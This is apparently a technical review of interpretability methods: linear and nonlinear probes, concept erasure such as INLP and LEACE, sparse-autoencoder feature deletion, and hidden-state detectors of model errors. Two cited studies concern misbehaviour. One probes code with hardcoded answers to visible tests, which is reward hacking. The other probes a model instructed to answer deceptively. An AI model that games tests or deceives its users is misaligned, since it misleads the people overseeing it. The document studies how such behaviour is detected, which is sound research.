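The old probe outputs zero on $h'$ in every row. But both numbers in $h'$ equal $1.5S + N$, which is positive exactly when $S$ is 1, so a refitted linear probe predicts $S$ correctly in every row.

The projection failed because the best direction for reading $S$ differs from the direction in which $S$ moves the hidden state. Changing $S$ changes only the first coordinate. Setting that coordinate to zero would leave $(0, N)$, from which no probe of any size could recover $S$.

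The result also depends on the refitted probe's capacity. If the hidden state is $(S+N,\ N)$, the projection leaves $N + S/2$. A linear probe's AUROC then falls from 1 to 0.75, while an MLP can still identify $S$ perfectly because the four combinations of $S$ and $N$ give four different values. In *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension*, Jin, Dong and colleagues (2026) prove more generally that if the hidden state is $(S+aN,\ N)$ with normally distributed $S$ and $N$, the first projection leaves some of the signal linearly readable for any nonzero $a$.

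Shared noise, as in the table, is a likelier explanation for what *Refit the Probe* found than the paper's own, which is that there are two copies of a label and the probe uses only the first. A probe could do that, but the paper's probes were trained with a penalty on large weights, which would make them split the weight evenly between exact copies, so the projection would delete both.

### One direction and the whole readable subspace

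*Refit the Probe* trained small networks with four layers and 128 numbers per hidden state. Some were transformers, and others used designs such as Mamba, which uses a running state carried along the sequence instead of attention. Each network had to output a label at every position. For parity, the label is whether the number of ones so far is odd. For $S_3$, it is the combined result of a series of rearrangements of three objects, which has six possible values. For Dyck, it is the number of brackets currently open, up to ten. The probes predicted the same labels from the hidden states.

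The paper's capacity check compared linear probes with MLPs at the key layer of four task-network pairs, covering parity and Dyck. The linear probes scored between 99.2% and 99.9%, which left little room for improvement, and the MLPs gained at most 0.75 percentage points. The check supports the claim that the labels are linearly readable at those layers. It cannot reveal a second, nonlinear code for the same label, because an MLP that used this code could barely outscore a linear probe already near 100%.

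The shuffled-trajectory control gave each sequence the complete run of labels from another sequence. This preserves how labels vary with position, such as the fact that few brackets can be open near the start. The control probes scored about 50% on parity, 24% on Dyck and 18% on $S_3$, which is what position alone predicts. The real probes scored between 94% and 100%, so position doesn't explain their success. Like other controls that shuffle labels by example, this one doesn't measure how much a probe can memorise.

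Deleting the probe's direction barely changed the accuracy of a refitted probe. On Dyck, accuracy stayed at 1.000 in the transformer's first layer, and on parity, it went from 0.987 to 0.988 in Mamba's last layer. The refitted probe was within 0.02 of the original accuracy in 58 of 60 runs. Refitting also succeeded after every direction that the probe used to tell the labels apart was deleted (ten directions for the eleven Dyck labels).

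The networks themselves reacted differently by task. Deleting the single direction cost them close to a third of their accuracy on Dyck but between 0 and 4.9% on parity and $S_3$. (The parity figures need some caution, since an appendix lists drops of 19% for Mamba and 32% for the transformer.)

According to the paper, neither small nor large drops are evidence about necessity. That is right for the small drops, because the network could have used what the projection left behind. The large drops are more informative. Removing random directions that carried about as much variance did almost no damage, so the later layers very probably do read the label along the probe's direction. But a large drop doesn't show that the network needed the label to be present at all, since the label was still there in another form.

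To remove the label more thoroughly, the paper used iterative nullspace projection (INLP). INLP fits a probe, projects out its direction, and fits another probe to what remains, repeating until no linear probe beats chance or 100 directions have been removed. The paper then deleted all these directions inside the running network. The table shows the share of the network's above-chance accuracy that this destroyed, and the effect of deleting the same number of random directions.

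| Task | Network | 32 directions | 32 random | Full run | Random, same number | Probe accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | Transformer | 0.52 | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.66 |
| Parity | Mamba | 0.37 | 0.00 | 0.46 | 0.00 | 0.51 |
| $S_3$ | Transformer | 0.49 | 0.00 | 0.97 | 0.04 | 0.19 |
| $S_3$ | Mamba | 0.43 | 0.00 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| Dyck | Transformer | 0.83 | 0.04 | 0.93 | 0.59 | 0.31 |
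| Dyck | Mamba | 0.56 | 0.03 | 0.70 | 0.31 | 0.45 |

*Refit the Probe* concludes that representations which had looked inert carry most of the task. On parity and $S_3$, the design almost guarantees this result. In all four of those rows, the erasure took place at the last layer, where only a normalisation step and the output matrix remain. Those steps are close to a linear probe, and they have to produce the label that the erasure made linearly unreadable. A large drop there shows that the erasure worked, but reveals little about how the network computes parity.

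In one parity run, removing 23 directions from Mamba's last layer with INLP reduced a fresh probe's accuracy to 0.514, yet the network lost no accuracy. Either the fresh probe missed some linearly encoded information, or the answer survived in a form that normalisation makes readable, such as the vector's length.

Dyck is the more informative test because the erasure was at the transformer's first layer, with three more layers after it. Deleting 32 directions removed 83% of the above-chance accuracy, compared with 4% for random ones, so the network clearly depends on something in that subspace. But even deleting 100 directions did not bring the probe down to chance, and deleting that many random directions removed 59% of the above-chance accuracy. The test can therefore be specific or close to complete, but not both.

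The same problem limits the results on larger pretrained networks. On parity, deleting up to 256 of 768 directions caused a drop of 71% in Pythia-160M and 89% in Mamba-130M, while deleting random subspaces caused drops of under 3%. Only 4 of the 16 runs across parity and Dyck reached chance.

### Deleting more than the property

Even a complete erasure with a large drop may not show that the network needs the property. In the toy example, the first projection leaves $1.5S + N$ along a single direction. INLP then deletes that direction, which also removes $N$. A network whose task depended only on $N$ would fail, and a researcher would wrongly conclude that it needed $S$. Random subspaces are a poor control for this mistake, because in a large hidden state they would mostly miss $N$.

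Jin and colleagues prove that INLP takes two steps whenever $a$ is nonzero, although deleting one well-chosen direction would be enough. The number of directions INLP removes therefore doesn't measure how many the network uses for a property.

LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) avoids much of this excess. For a property with two values, it estimates the signal with the best linear combination and subtracts that estimate along the line between the two class averages. In the toy example, $(3S+N,\ N)$ becomes $(N,\ N)$, which removes all information about $S$ while preserving $N$.

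Razdan and Balamurugan (2026), in *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain*, compared the two methods on three language models and seven traits, such as sycophancy and humour. After each edit, they trained a new linear probe to tell whether the model's instructions had asked for the trait or its opposite. They measured the size of an edit as the squared change it makes, relative to the variance of the hidden states.

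| Edit | Directions deleted | Fresh probe's accuracy | Size of edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.893 | 0 |
| Soft filter | 0 | 0.893 | 0.001 |
| LEACE | 1 | 0.663 | 0.079 |
| INLP | 1 | 0.829 | 0.079 |
| INLP | 20 | 0.669 | 0.551 |
| Random | 20 | 0.891 | 0.439 |

INLP had to remove 20 directions and make an edit seven times as large to match LEACE. Neither method brought the refitted probe down to chance (0.5), probably because 120 examples are too few to locate the right direction among the 1,536 to 4,096 numbers of a hidden state.

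*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports a similar contrast for probes that predict whether a model's answer is correct. Removing one direction with RLACE, which searches for the projection that hurts linear probes most, brought the AUC to about 0.5 in all five models, but 32 rounds of INLP left it between 0.58 and 0.75. Overfitting may explain part of the difference. On GPT-2, the INLP probe began with an AUC of 1.00 on its training data, well above the 0.766 reported before RLACE, so the directions INLP removed partly reflected noise in the training sample. The paper takes the RLACE result to confirm that the direction is necessary for detecting correctness, but this result is about probes and doesn't show whether the model uses the direction to answer.

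All these methods remove only what linear probes can detect. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, point out that a nonlinear probe can recover a property after linear erasure. They train an encoder whose output should be independent of the property but, when combined with it, should be sufficient to reconstruct the original vector. Their proof of complete erasure requires exact independence and perfect reconstruction, and they note that training on a finite sample may achieve neither. The obvious next step for *Refit the Probe* is to train its MLP on the erased hidden states, where the linear copy of the label would no longer mask any nonlinear copy.

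### Shrinking a direction without deleting it

The soft filter in the table changed the hidden states but left the fresh probe's accuracy at 0.893. It is the complement of a conceptor, a matrix fitted to the directions along which a set of hidden states varies. The filter shrinks deviations from the average $m$ along those directions, multiplying each by

$$1 - c_i = \frac{1}{1 + \alpha^2 \lambda_i},$$

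where $\lambda_i$ is the variance along direction $i$ and $\alpha$ is the conceptor parameter called "aperture", which sets how strongly the filter acts.

For any finite $\alpha$ the multiplier is greater than zero, so the filter is invertible. Write it as $h' = m + A(h - m)$, where $A$ is the matrix that does the shrinking. A linear probe's score $s(h) = w \cdot h + b$ can then be rewritten in terms of $h'$ by substituting $h = m + A^{-1}(h' - m)$:

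$$s(h) = (A^{-\top} w)\cdot h' + b + w\cdot m - (A^{-\top} w)\cdot m.$$

If the filter shrinks a direction to a tenth of its size, the refitted probe multiplies the corresponding weight by ten. Every affine score (a weighted sum plus a constant) of the original representation can therefore be computed exactly from the filtered one, with new weights and a new constant. An MLP can make the same correction in its first layer. The best attainable score is unchanged, so the filter doesn't restrict the probe's aperture.

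Real probes may still do worse after strong shrinking. Most are trained with a penalty on large weights, and a shrunken direction needs a large weight, so the filter in effect reduces the probe's capacity to use that direction. Razdan and Balamurugan's measurements hardly test this. At their setting, $c_i$ never exceeded 0.17 in the filters fitted to the full data, so no direction shrank by more than about a sixth. Their matching scores are therefore much weaker evidence than the algebra.

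Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tried both shrinking and deletion on four language models given the same mathematics problems in eleven languages. They estimated a subspace associated with language and removed a fraction $\lambda$ of each hidden state's component in it. The edit is invertible when $\lambda$ is below 1 and deletes the component when $\lambda$ equals 1.

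After a ten-dimensional subspace was deleted at a middle layer, a frozen probe, trained on the original hidden states, identified the language only 24% to 36% of the time in three of the models. A retrained probe's accuracy stayed above 99.7% at every layer and deletion strength tested. The frozen probe's failure shows only that the edit disturbed the directions that probe relied on. Because the retrained probe still succeeded at full strength, language must also be readable outside the subspace.

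The network's later layers resemble the frozen probe because their weights don't adapt to the edit. When Punglia and colleagues applied a half-strength edit while Qwen2.5-7B was generating answers, the share of responses in the requested language fell from 99.8% to 80.6%. A half-strength edit is invertible, so it can change behaviour substantially without destroying any information. A change in behaviour is therefore not evidence of erasure.

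### A feature basis that misses most of the signal

A sparse autoencoder offers another way to cut up a hidden state. It is a separate network that approximates the hidden state as a sum of learned directions, called features, of which only a few are active at a time:

$$h = \sum_i f_i\, d_i + e.$$

Here $f_i$ is the activity of feature $i$, $d_i$ is its direction, and $e$ is the error, the part of the representation that the features fail to reproduce. Researchers can delete chosen features and see whether a probe's prediction changes.

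*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) studies a probe on Qwen3-8B that detects reward hacking in code, here meaning programs with hardcoded answers to the visible tests. Deleting the 50 autoencoder features that best accounted for the probe's output flipped 32.7% of its predictions when the probe was applied to the autoencoder's reconstruction, but only 2.1% when it was applied to the raw activations.

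The error term explains this. The probe's margin, its score relative to the decision boundary, averaged 3.84 on raw activations. The reconstruction accounted for 1.00 of this (26%) and the error for 2.84 (74%). Suppose deleting some features lowers the margin by 1.5. On the reconstruction, the margin falls from 1.00 to −0.50 and the prediction flips, but on the raw activations it falls from 3.84 to 2.34 and the prediction stays the same.

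The 32.7% therefore describes a probe that receives only the reconstruction, a narrower aperture than the original probe had. The 2.1% shows only that the original probe has enough signal elsewhere to reach the same answer, so the features may still be relevant to it. Tiwari and colleagues take the case as a warning to check that a probe's signal survives reconstruction before interpreting any deletion of features. Overall reconstruction quality can't replace that check, because an autoencoder may reproduce most of a hidden state and still miss the direction a probe uses.

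### Readable and used information

In their main experiment, Tiwari and colleagues studied a probe for true and false statements on Gemma-2-9B, which they had instructed to answer deceptively. Deleting the probe's whole direction flipped the model's own true-or-false answer on 18.1% of statements, so the model does use something along it. Deleting the 16 features most closely aligned with the probe flipped 6.1% of answers. Deleting 16 features that ranked high for both alignment and estimated influence on the answer flipped 12.1%, although it moved the probe's output less than a third as much. Deleting 16 random features flipped 0.8%. A feature's weight in the probe is therefore a poor guide to how much the model relies on that feature.

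In *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model*, Zhang, Bietti and colleagues (2026) found that each of the two can occur without the other. They examined the twelve attention heads (parallel units of the attention step) in the first layer of AION-1, a network that predicts a galaxy's redshift, a stand-in for its distance, from brightness measurements and an image.

One head gave the best linear readout of how spread out a galaxy is, with an $R^2$ of 0.767. Silencing it changed the $R^2$ of the redshift prediction by less than 0.002, for both compact and extended galaxies. The change was small because the other eleven heads carry the same information, and a probe refitted to them reached an $R^2$ of 0.771. Another head gave only a weak readout of dust, with an $R^2$ of 0.264, but silencing it lowered the redshift $R^2$ by 0.052, compared with at most 0.003 for any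 other head in that layer. The researchers could not work out what this head computes.

They also tested whether the network needs information about a galaxy's extent. After they applied LEACE to the first layer's output, the $R^2$ of a linear probe on the average over all tokens fell from 0.903 to 0, so the erasure had succeeded by the refitting test. But right after the next layer's attention step, a probe could again recover the extent, with an $R^2$ of 0.909, compared with 0.912 in the untouched network. The individual tokens probably still held enough information about the image for attention to recompute the extent.

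The erasure lowered the score of a redshift probe on the network's final output from 0.918 to 0.865, a drop of 0.053, compared with 0.011 for an eraser fitted to shuffled labels. Even if the score had not dropped, that would have been little evidence that the network didn't need the property, because the property had returned one layer later. Refitting a probe at the edited layer can confirm that an erasure worked there, but researchers also need to refit at later layers before they take a small drop as evidence that the network can do without the property.

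## Error detection: hidden states compared with the visible output

Deleting directions from a hidden state tests what the remaining directions supply. Researchers can run a similar test on the whole hidden state by predicting a property from everything else that is available, then checking how much adding the hidden state improves the prediction. This test matters for probes that predict whether a language model's answer is wrong, because the output already contains clues, such as a low probability for the answer or a different answer when the model is asked again. A probe that detects only those clues is of little use to anyone who can see them.

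### Gains over a combined baseline

In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) measured what hidden states add to error detection in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, using two cybersecurity tasks. In one, the model answered multiple-choice questions. In the other, it read the description of an attack technique or software weakness and named its catalogue identifier. A response counted as wrong only if it contained an identifier that doesn't exist, so a real identifier for the wrong technique was not counted as an error.

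Their output baseline, $S^*$, combines five groups of features: the answer itself, surface features such as length, the text, the prompt, and signals from generation such as token probabilities and agreement between repeated samples. A logistic regression turns each group into a score, and another combines the five scores. The hidden-state score, $H$, comes from a linear probe at 70% of the network's depth. It reads the hidden state at the answer letter, or an average over the tokens of the identifiers. The fused model receives the same five scores plus $H$, and the gain is

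$$\Delta_H = \text{AUROC}(S^* + H) - \text{AUROC}(S^*).$$

| Model | Task | Output baseline | Hidden states alone | Both | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Identifiers | 0.9889 | 0.9438 | 0.9905 | 0.0016 |
| Llama | Identifiers | 0.9712 | 0.9148 | 0.9752 | 0.0040 |
| Qwen | Multiple choice | 0.8198 | 0.8292 | 0.8487 | 0.0289 |
| Llama | Multiple choice | 0.7465 | 0.7916 | 0.8061 | 0.0596 |

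All four gains have 95% confidence intervals above zero, but their size depends heavily on how much of the response the baseline is given. In the multiple-choice rows, the baseline's only response text was the wording of the chosen option. Llama usually wrote an explanation too, and its median response was 886 characters long. When Li and colleagues gave the baseline Llama's full response, the baseline's AUROC rose from 0.7465 to 0.7699, while the fused model's rose only from 0.8061 to 0.8076, so the gain fell from 0.0596 to 0.0377. A classifier that counts words and character strings in the response could therefore capture more than a third of what the hidden states had seemed to add. Qwen's typical response was a single letter, and its gain barely changed.

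Removing the generation signals instead raised Qwen's multiple-choice gain to 0.2567, because the baseline dropped to 0.5684. A large gain can therefore result from a poor baseline. The fused model also got worse, falling from 0.8487 to 0.8251, which is below the 0.8292 of the hidden-state score alone.

A combined baseline can score lower than one of its own parts, so Li and colleagues also compared it with each group of signals separately. For Qwen's multiple-choice answers, the combined baseline scored 0.0059 below the generation signals alone. This was within their preset tolerance of 0.02, but the gain from hidden states would be 0.0230 instead of 0.0289 if measured against the generation signals. The problem is bigger in *Confidence Without Cause* (2026), which predicts language models' sensitivity to shortcuts in physics problems. Adding hidden states to a combined baseline raised its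 AUROC from 0.705 to 0.772. But a baseline fitted to entropy alone (how widely the model spreads its probability over possible outputs) scored 0.727, which would reduce the gain from 0.067 to 0.045. The confidence interval for the 0.067 gain already includes zero.

### Why a better probe may add little

On the identifier task, Li and colleagues also tried to improve Qwen's probe. They turned each identifier into a standalone statement that the identifier exists in the catalogue, ran the model on the statement, and trained a probe on the new hidden states. They scored each response by the highest score among its statements. The hidden-state AUROC rose from 0.9438 to 0.9780, but the gain over the visible output rose only from 0.0016 to 0.0043.

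Suppose a model makes 100 errors, 50 with low confidence and 50 with high confidence. The low-confidence errors can be detected from its output probabilities. A detector that flags a share $p$ of the errors and no correct answers has an AUROC of $(1+p)/2$.

| Detector | Hesitant errors flagged | Confident errors flagged | AUROC alone | AUROC with output | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 50 | 0 | 0.75 | – | – |
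| Probe A | 20 | 5 | 0.625 | 0.775 | 0.025 |
| Probe B | 45 | 5 | 0.75 | 0.775 | 0.025 |
| Probe C | 0 | 20 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.10 |

Used alone, probe B detects errors far better than probe A, but the output already reveals every additional error that probe B catches. Probe C performs worst of the three when used alone, but it adds the most to what the output reveals.

No probe could add more than 0.0111 to a baseline with an AUROC of 0.9889, which misranks only 1.11% of the pairs of one wrong and one correct response. The statement probe's contribution doesn't look small when measured as the share of misranked pairs it removed. That share was 39%, compared with 14% for the original probe, while Llama's multiple-choice gain of 0.0377 was a 16% reduction in its own misranked pairs.

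The probe's result may, however, come largely from memorised labels. Whether an identifier exists never changes, so a probe can memorise its label, as it could Hewitt and Liang's random tags. For Qwen, a baseline that uses only the identifier reaches an AUROC of 0.9826. About 94% of the test statements also appeared word for word in the training data. There are only 870 distinct statements and each hidden state contains 3,584 numbers, so even a linear probe has enough parameters to memorise the labels. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their data don't support an estimate for unseen identifiers.

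Changing the probe's capacity had mixed effects. On the identifiers, an MLP alone scored lower than the linear probe alone (0.9330 against 0.9438) but had a slightly larger gain (0.0024 against 0.0016). This matches the invented example, although the confidence intervals overlap too much to be sure. On multiple choice, the MLP alone scored 0.7826 against the linear probe's 0.8292, and its gain of 0.0045 was smaller than the linear probe's. Many of the MLP fits had not converged, so the training is a more likely cause of these lower results than the hidden states.

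The way Li and colleagues combine the scores could also make the gain too small. They train $H$ to predict errors in general, with no emphasis on those the baseline misses, and the last step can only add weighted scores. This method would miss a signal that matters only in combination with a feature of the output, like the second bit in the XOR example. The conditional probes of Hewitt and colleagues, which receive the baseline and the hidden state together, could detect such a signal if they were nonlinear.

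### Another model reading the same question

In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026), 202 features of wording and length predicted with an AUROC of only 0.564 whether a model would change its answer, and they added nothing to a baseline built from measures such as the model's confidence. Hidden states could beat these features simply because they reflect how hard a question is, which any capable language model might judge from the text.

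Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, used a second language model as the baseline. They trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly from its hidden state at the end of the question. They then trained the same kind of probe to predict the first model's correctness from another model's hidden states for the same question. The study covered three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, three sets of factual questions and two sets of mathematics problems.

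On the full test sets, a model's own hidden states had little or no advantage over another model's. But the models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematics problems, so a probe that detects whether Llama knows an answer will usually predict Qwen's success too. Ashuach and colleagues then scored the same probes only on questions where the two models' results differed. On the factual questions, the model's own hidden states predicted its success better in all nine combinations of model and dataset. Their advantage was between 0.015 and 0.034 AUC in a version of the test that added a larger model as another source. They had no advantage on mathematics. MLP probes gave the same pattern, so using linear probes doesn't explain it.

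The selected questions favour a model's own probe. If Llama is right exactly when Qwen is wrong, a probe that has learned to detect Llama's success will mispredict Qwen's, so the selection makes the other model's signal misleading rather than just uninformative. The leads of a model's own probe on factual questions are still decent evidence that some of the signal is specific to each model, but they overstate its size. The mathematics result is more persuasive, since a model's own hidden states gave no advantage even on questions selected this way.

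### Output confidence and token loss

The probes in *Masked by Consensus* took their input from the question, before the model answered, and the comparison left out the model's confidence in its output. *Architecture Determines Observability in Transformers* (Carmichael, 2026) controlled for confidence in 13 models. It measured token loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token. Linear probes used hidden states to predict whether this loss would be higher than expected from two controls: the highest probability in the model's output distribution and the norm (length) of the hidden-state vector.

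The main measure is a partial correlation. It ranks all the quantities, removes what the controls predict from both the probe's score and the loss, and correlates what is left. With a single control $c$, the formula is

$$\rho_{sy\cdot c} = \frac{\rho_{sy} - \rho_{sc}\,\rho_{yc}}{\sqrt{(1-\rho_{sc}^2)(1-\rho_{yc}^2)}},$$

where $s$ is the probe's score and $y$ the loss. If the control had a correlation of −0.6 with both, for example, a raw correlation of 0.549 would fall to about 0.30.

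In the smallest GPT-2 model, with 124 million parameters, the raw correlation was 0.549. Controlling for the highest probability reduced it to 0.283, and controlling for the norm as well reduced it to 0.282. Across the 13 models, the two controls removed 57.7% of the raw correlation on average. In GPT-2, an MLP that predicted loss from the same two controls left a correlation of 0.289, so the remainder wasn't an artefact of assuming a linear relation. Probes trained on shuffled labels averaged 0.014.

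The highest probability is an incomplete summary of the output, though. Suppose a model gives its most likely token a probability of one half. If the other half goes to a single token, the entropy is 1 bit, but if it is spread evenly over 1,024 tokens, the entropy is 6 bits. For a well-calibrated model, the expected loss equals the entropy, so these two predictions have very different expected losses despite having the same highest probability. A probe that detected this difference would appear to find information missing from the output, even though the output distribution contains it. When Carmichael added entropy to the controls, the correlation in GPT-2 fell further, to 0.196.

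The strictest control was an MLP trained to predict loss from the final layer's hidden state, which determines the whole output distribution. Controlling for its predictions reduced the partial correlation at layer 8 of GPT-2 from 0.288 to 0.140. In Qwen2.5-7B, widening the MLP from 64 to 512 units left the remaining correlation stable, so the MLP was probably not too small. A linear probe on the middle layers of these models does seem to detect information about loss that the tested predictors did not extract from the final layer.

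The probe's practical value is less clear. On GPT-2, Carmichael flagged the 10% of tokens that the probe ranked as most suspicious and, separately, the 10% with the lowest confidence, counting a loss above the median as an error. The probe caught 10.8% of the errors that confidence had missed, 2.7 percentage points more than the 8.1% that a random choice of tokens would have caught.

Other comparisons with output confidence disagree about whether hidden states have an advantage. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), activations predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.59, against 0.62 for calibrated confidence. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) found that most of a probe's lead over a model's stated answers could be recovered from the output margin, the difference between the model's scores for the possible answers. The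 model's cut-off between those answers was badly placed, and it can be corrected without access to activations. After every such correction, probes kept a lead of 0.008 to 0.076 AUC.

Probes on hidden states outperform output-based methods most on TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around popular misconceptions. In *The Confidence Manifold*, the probes scored 0.80 to 0.94 on it, while output-based methods scored 0.44 to 0.64. A model that has learned a misconception states it with confidence, so the error can't be detected from its output probabilities. Yet Carmichael's probes, trained on Wikipedia text, scored between 0.499 and 0.568 on fluent falsehoods from the same benchmark. The successful probes were trained on labelled examples of true and false answers. They may have found a signal for truth that can't be learned from token loss, or they may have learned the typical wording of the benchmark's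 false answers.

### Larger probes where the signal collapsed

With confidence controlled for, the partial correlation was only about 0.09 in Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B, and about 0.10 in the Pythia models with 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters. Carmichael calls this a collapse and treats 0.21 as the lower limit for a healthy model.

Carmichael trained linear probes throughout each network to check whether the signal had moved to another layer. The probes scored no higher than 0.12 at any layer of the two Llama models and stayed near 0.10 at every depth of the two Pythia models. He also trained larger probes, MLPs with 64 or 128 hidden units, choosing their settings on separate data. The table gives scores on test data.

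| Model | Layer | Linear | MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0 | 0.088 | 0.102 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 27 | 0.104 | 0.147 |
| Pythia 410M | 2 | 0.126 | 0.139 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 17 | 0.129 | 0.172 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 11 | 0.174 | 0.198 |
| GPT-2 124M | 8 | 0.293 | 0.339 |

The MLPs scored higher everywhere but didn't bring any collapsed model up to 0.21. The layer sweep rules out a linear signal of normal strength elsewhere in these networks, and the MLPs rule out a nonlinear one that probes of this size could decode at the layers shown. The 0.21 boundary is less sharp than the word "collapse" suggests. It comes from validation data, and on the test data Gemma 3 1B, which counts as healthy, also falls below it. Pythia 1.4B is only 0.026 behind.

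Both checks would miss a nonlinear signal at some other layer, because the sweep used linear probes and the MLPs were trained on only one or two layers per model. In Llama 3.2 3B, the MLP scored 0.102 at the layer selected with the linear probe and 0.147 at layer 27. Training an MLP at every layer would test for a nonlinear signal at the remaining layers.

Carmichael also followed Pythia 1.4B through training. Its partial correlation was 0.314 after 1,000 steps and 0.106 at the end, and he concludes that training erased the signal. But a partial correlation can also fall because the output improves, just as Llama's multiple-choice gain fell when its baseline received the full response. Pythia 1.4B did get steadily better at predicting text. If the raw correlation held steady while the partial one fell, the hidden states would still carry the signal, and the output would now carry it too.

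### More inputs without more information

Widening a probe's aperture also gives it more weights to fit. In *TriLens*, Yang, Gong and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these two effects in a detector of hallucinations, which are fluent but false or unsupported answers. At each layer they apply the logit lens to three vectors: what the attention step adds, what the feed-forward step adds, and the resulting hidden state. They keep only the entropy of each result, so a network with $L$ layers gives the probe $3L$ numbers instead of $L$ from the hidden states alone. For Gemma-2-9B that is 126 instead of 42, and the first layer of the MLP probe grows from 5,376 weights to 16,128.

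Yang and colleagues repeated the hidden-state entropies three times to match the input size without adding information. They also compressed the full set of entropies back to $L$ numbers by principal component analysis. The table averages AUROC over three models and four benchmarks.

| Input to the probe | Numbers | Linear | MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden-state entropies | $L$ | 0.814 | 0.817 |
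| The same, repeated three times | $3L$ | 0.814 | 0.829 |
| All three entropies, compressed | $L$ | – | 0.853 |
| All three entropies | $3L$ | 0.878 | 0.869 |

Repeating the input could hardly have made a difference to a linear probe. Three weights on copies of the same number $x$ give $w_1x + w_2x + w_3x$, which is the same as one weight on $x$, so the probe can't compute anything new. Repetition only makes the penalty on large weights a third as strong. The tie between the repeated and single inputs shows that a weaker penalty doesn't explain the advantage of the full set, but it doesn't rule out greater capacity as the explanation, because repeating the input adds no capacity.

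The MLP can't compute anything new from the copies either, yet its score rose in all 12 cases, by 0.012 on average, nearly a quarter of the 0.052 gained by using all three entropies. The improvement must therefore come from how the larger input changes training. Without this control, it would have looked like a contribution from the attention and feed-forward steps.

Compression is the stronger check. With the same number of inputs and weights as the hidden-state entropies, the compressed set scored higher in 11 of 12 cases, by 0.036 on average, so extra weights can't account for most of the improvement. The full set scored a further 0.016 higher, but the reason is ambiguous because compression discards information as well as weights. The MLPs did worse here than in the main experiment, where the full set averaged 0.909, so these proportions may not carry over. Yang and colleagues also replaced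 each layer's three entropies with their average, maximum or minimum. All three summaries scored below the hidden-state entropies alone, which suggests that merging the entropies destroys the useful differences between them but provides little evidence about the effect of input size.

The controls don't show how much TriLens adds to the visible output, because one of its inputs, the hidden-state entropy at the last layer, is the entropy of the model's next-token distribution. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, this entropy alone gave an AUROC of 0.834 for Llama-3-8B, compared with 0.886 for TriLens with an MLP. The main comparison makes the difference look much larger because its entropy baseline, averaged over the length of the answer, scored only 0.593. Adding the other entropies to the last-layer one, as Li and colleagues did with hidden states, would measure the gain properly.

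The signal could also come from the text of the answers. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) examined benchmarks that supply ready-made correct and hallucinated answers, including HaluEval, which TriLens also uses. A score based only on the word overlap between an answer and the reference answer reached an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval. That score needs the reference answer, so it doesn't show how well a detector could do from the answer alone. Training a word-count classifier on the same sequences as TriLens would test this.

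Hussain and Kantarcioglu tested 22 detectors on HaluBench, where they say models write the answers freely. The overlap score was at chance, and most of the detectors were close to chance, but two supervised probes on hidden states reached about 0.91. For a model with 70 billion parameters, one probe uses 8,192 numbers from a single layer and the other uses 49,164 numbers built from differences between layers, so the wider input made almost no difference. These results rule out word overlap with a reference as the explanation for the probes' success, but not other cues in the text, because the overlap score has no adjustable weights and the probes have thousands. On RAGTruth, where people checked generated answers against source documents, every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57.

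## Reading a reasoning model's state from activations, text and expert routing

A reasoning model often writes thousands of tokens of working before it answers, which gives a text baseline far more to use than a short reply would. *Beyond the Trace* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares three sources for predicting whether a reasoning model's final answer will be correct: the model's hidden states, the text it wrote, and its routing (which parts of the network processed each token).

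Their main model was gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI reasoning model with low, medium and high effort settings. They sampled up to 64 runs per setting on each of 120 competition math questions, and repeated much of the work on gpt-oss-120b and two versions of Qwen3-30B-A3B.

### The Jacobian lens and the 64 axes

The logit lens, which reads an intermediate hidden state as if it were the final one, works poorly in early layers, because the layers in between still have to transform that state. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, replace those layers with their average effect. A small change to the hidden state at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ changes the final hidden states at that position and later ones, and the matrix of these rates of change is called a Jacobian. The Jacobian lens averages it over positions and a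 thousand prompts,

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\,t'\ge t,\,\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],$$

and then applies the output matrix to $J_\ell h$ to score every token in the vocabulary. A high score marks a word that the hidden state tends to make the model write in some context, even if the model never writes it in this one. When Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 copied a sentence about a painting under instructions to concentrate on citrus fruits, "orange" topped the list at several layers. The lens is fitted without labels, so it cannot memorise a task, but it finds only concepts that a single token can name. Outside replications disagree about it. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* reports replicating the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, while *J-Lens: A Failed Replication on GPT-2* found the lens worse than the logit lens at all 11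 layers tested.

One score per vocabulary token is too many to follow through a long run, so Chen and colleagues condensed the scores into 64 axes, called J64. They took 400 hidden states from runs on 24 of the questions, found the vocabulary directions that best reconstructed them, merged those that pointed nearly the same way, and kept 64 groups. They named the axes afterwards ("caution", "arithmetic", "constraint") and used no information about correct answers. Each reading is a fixed linear function of the hidden state, and a run's J64 is the average of its readings over all tokens.

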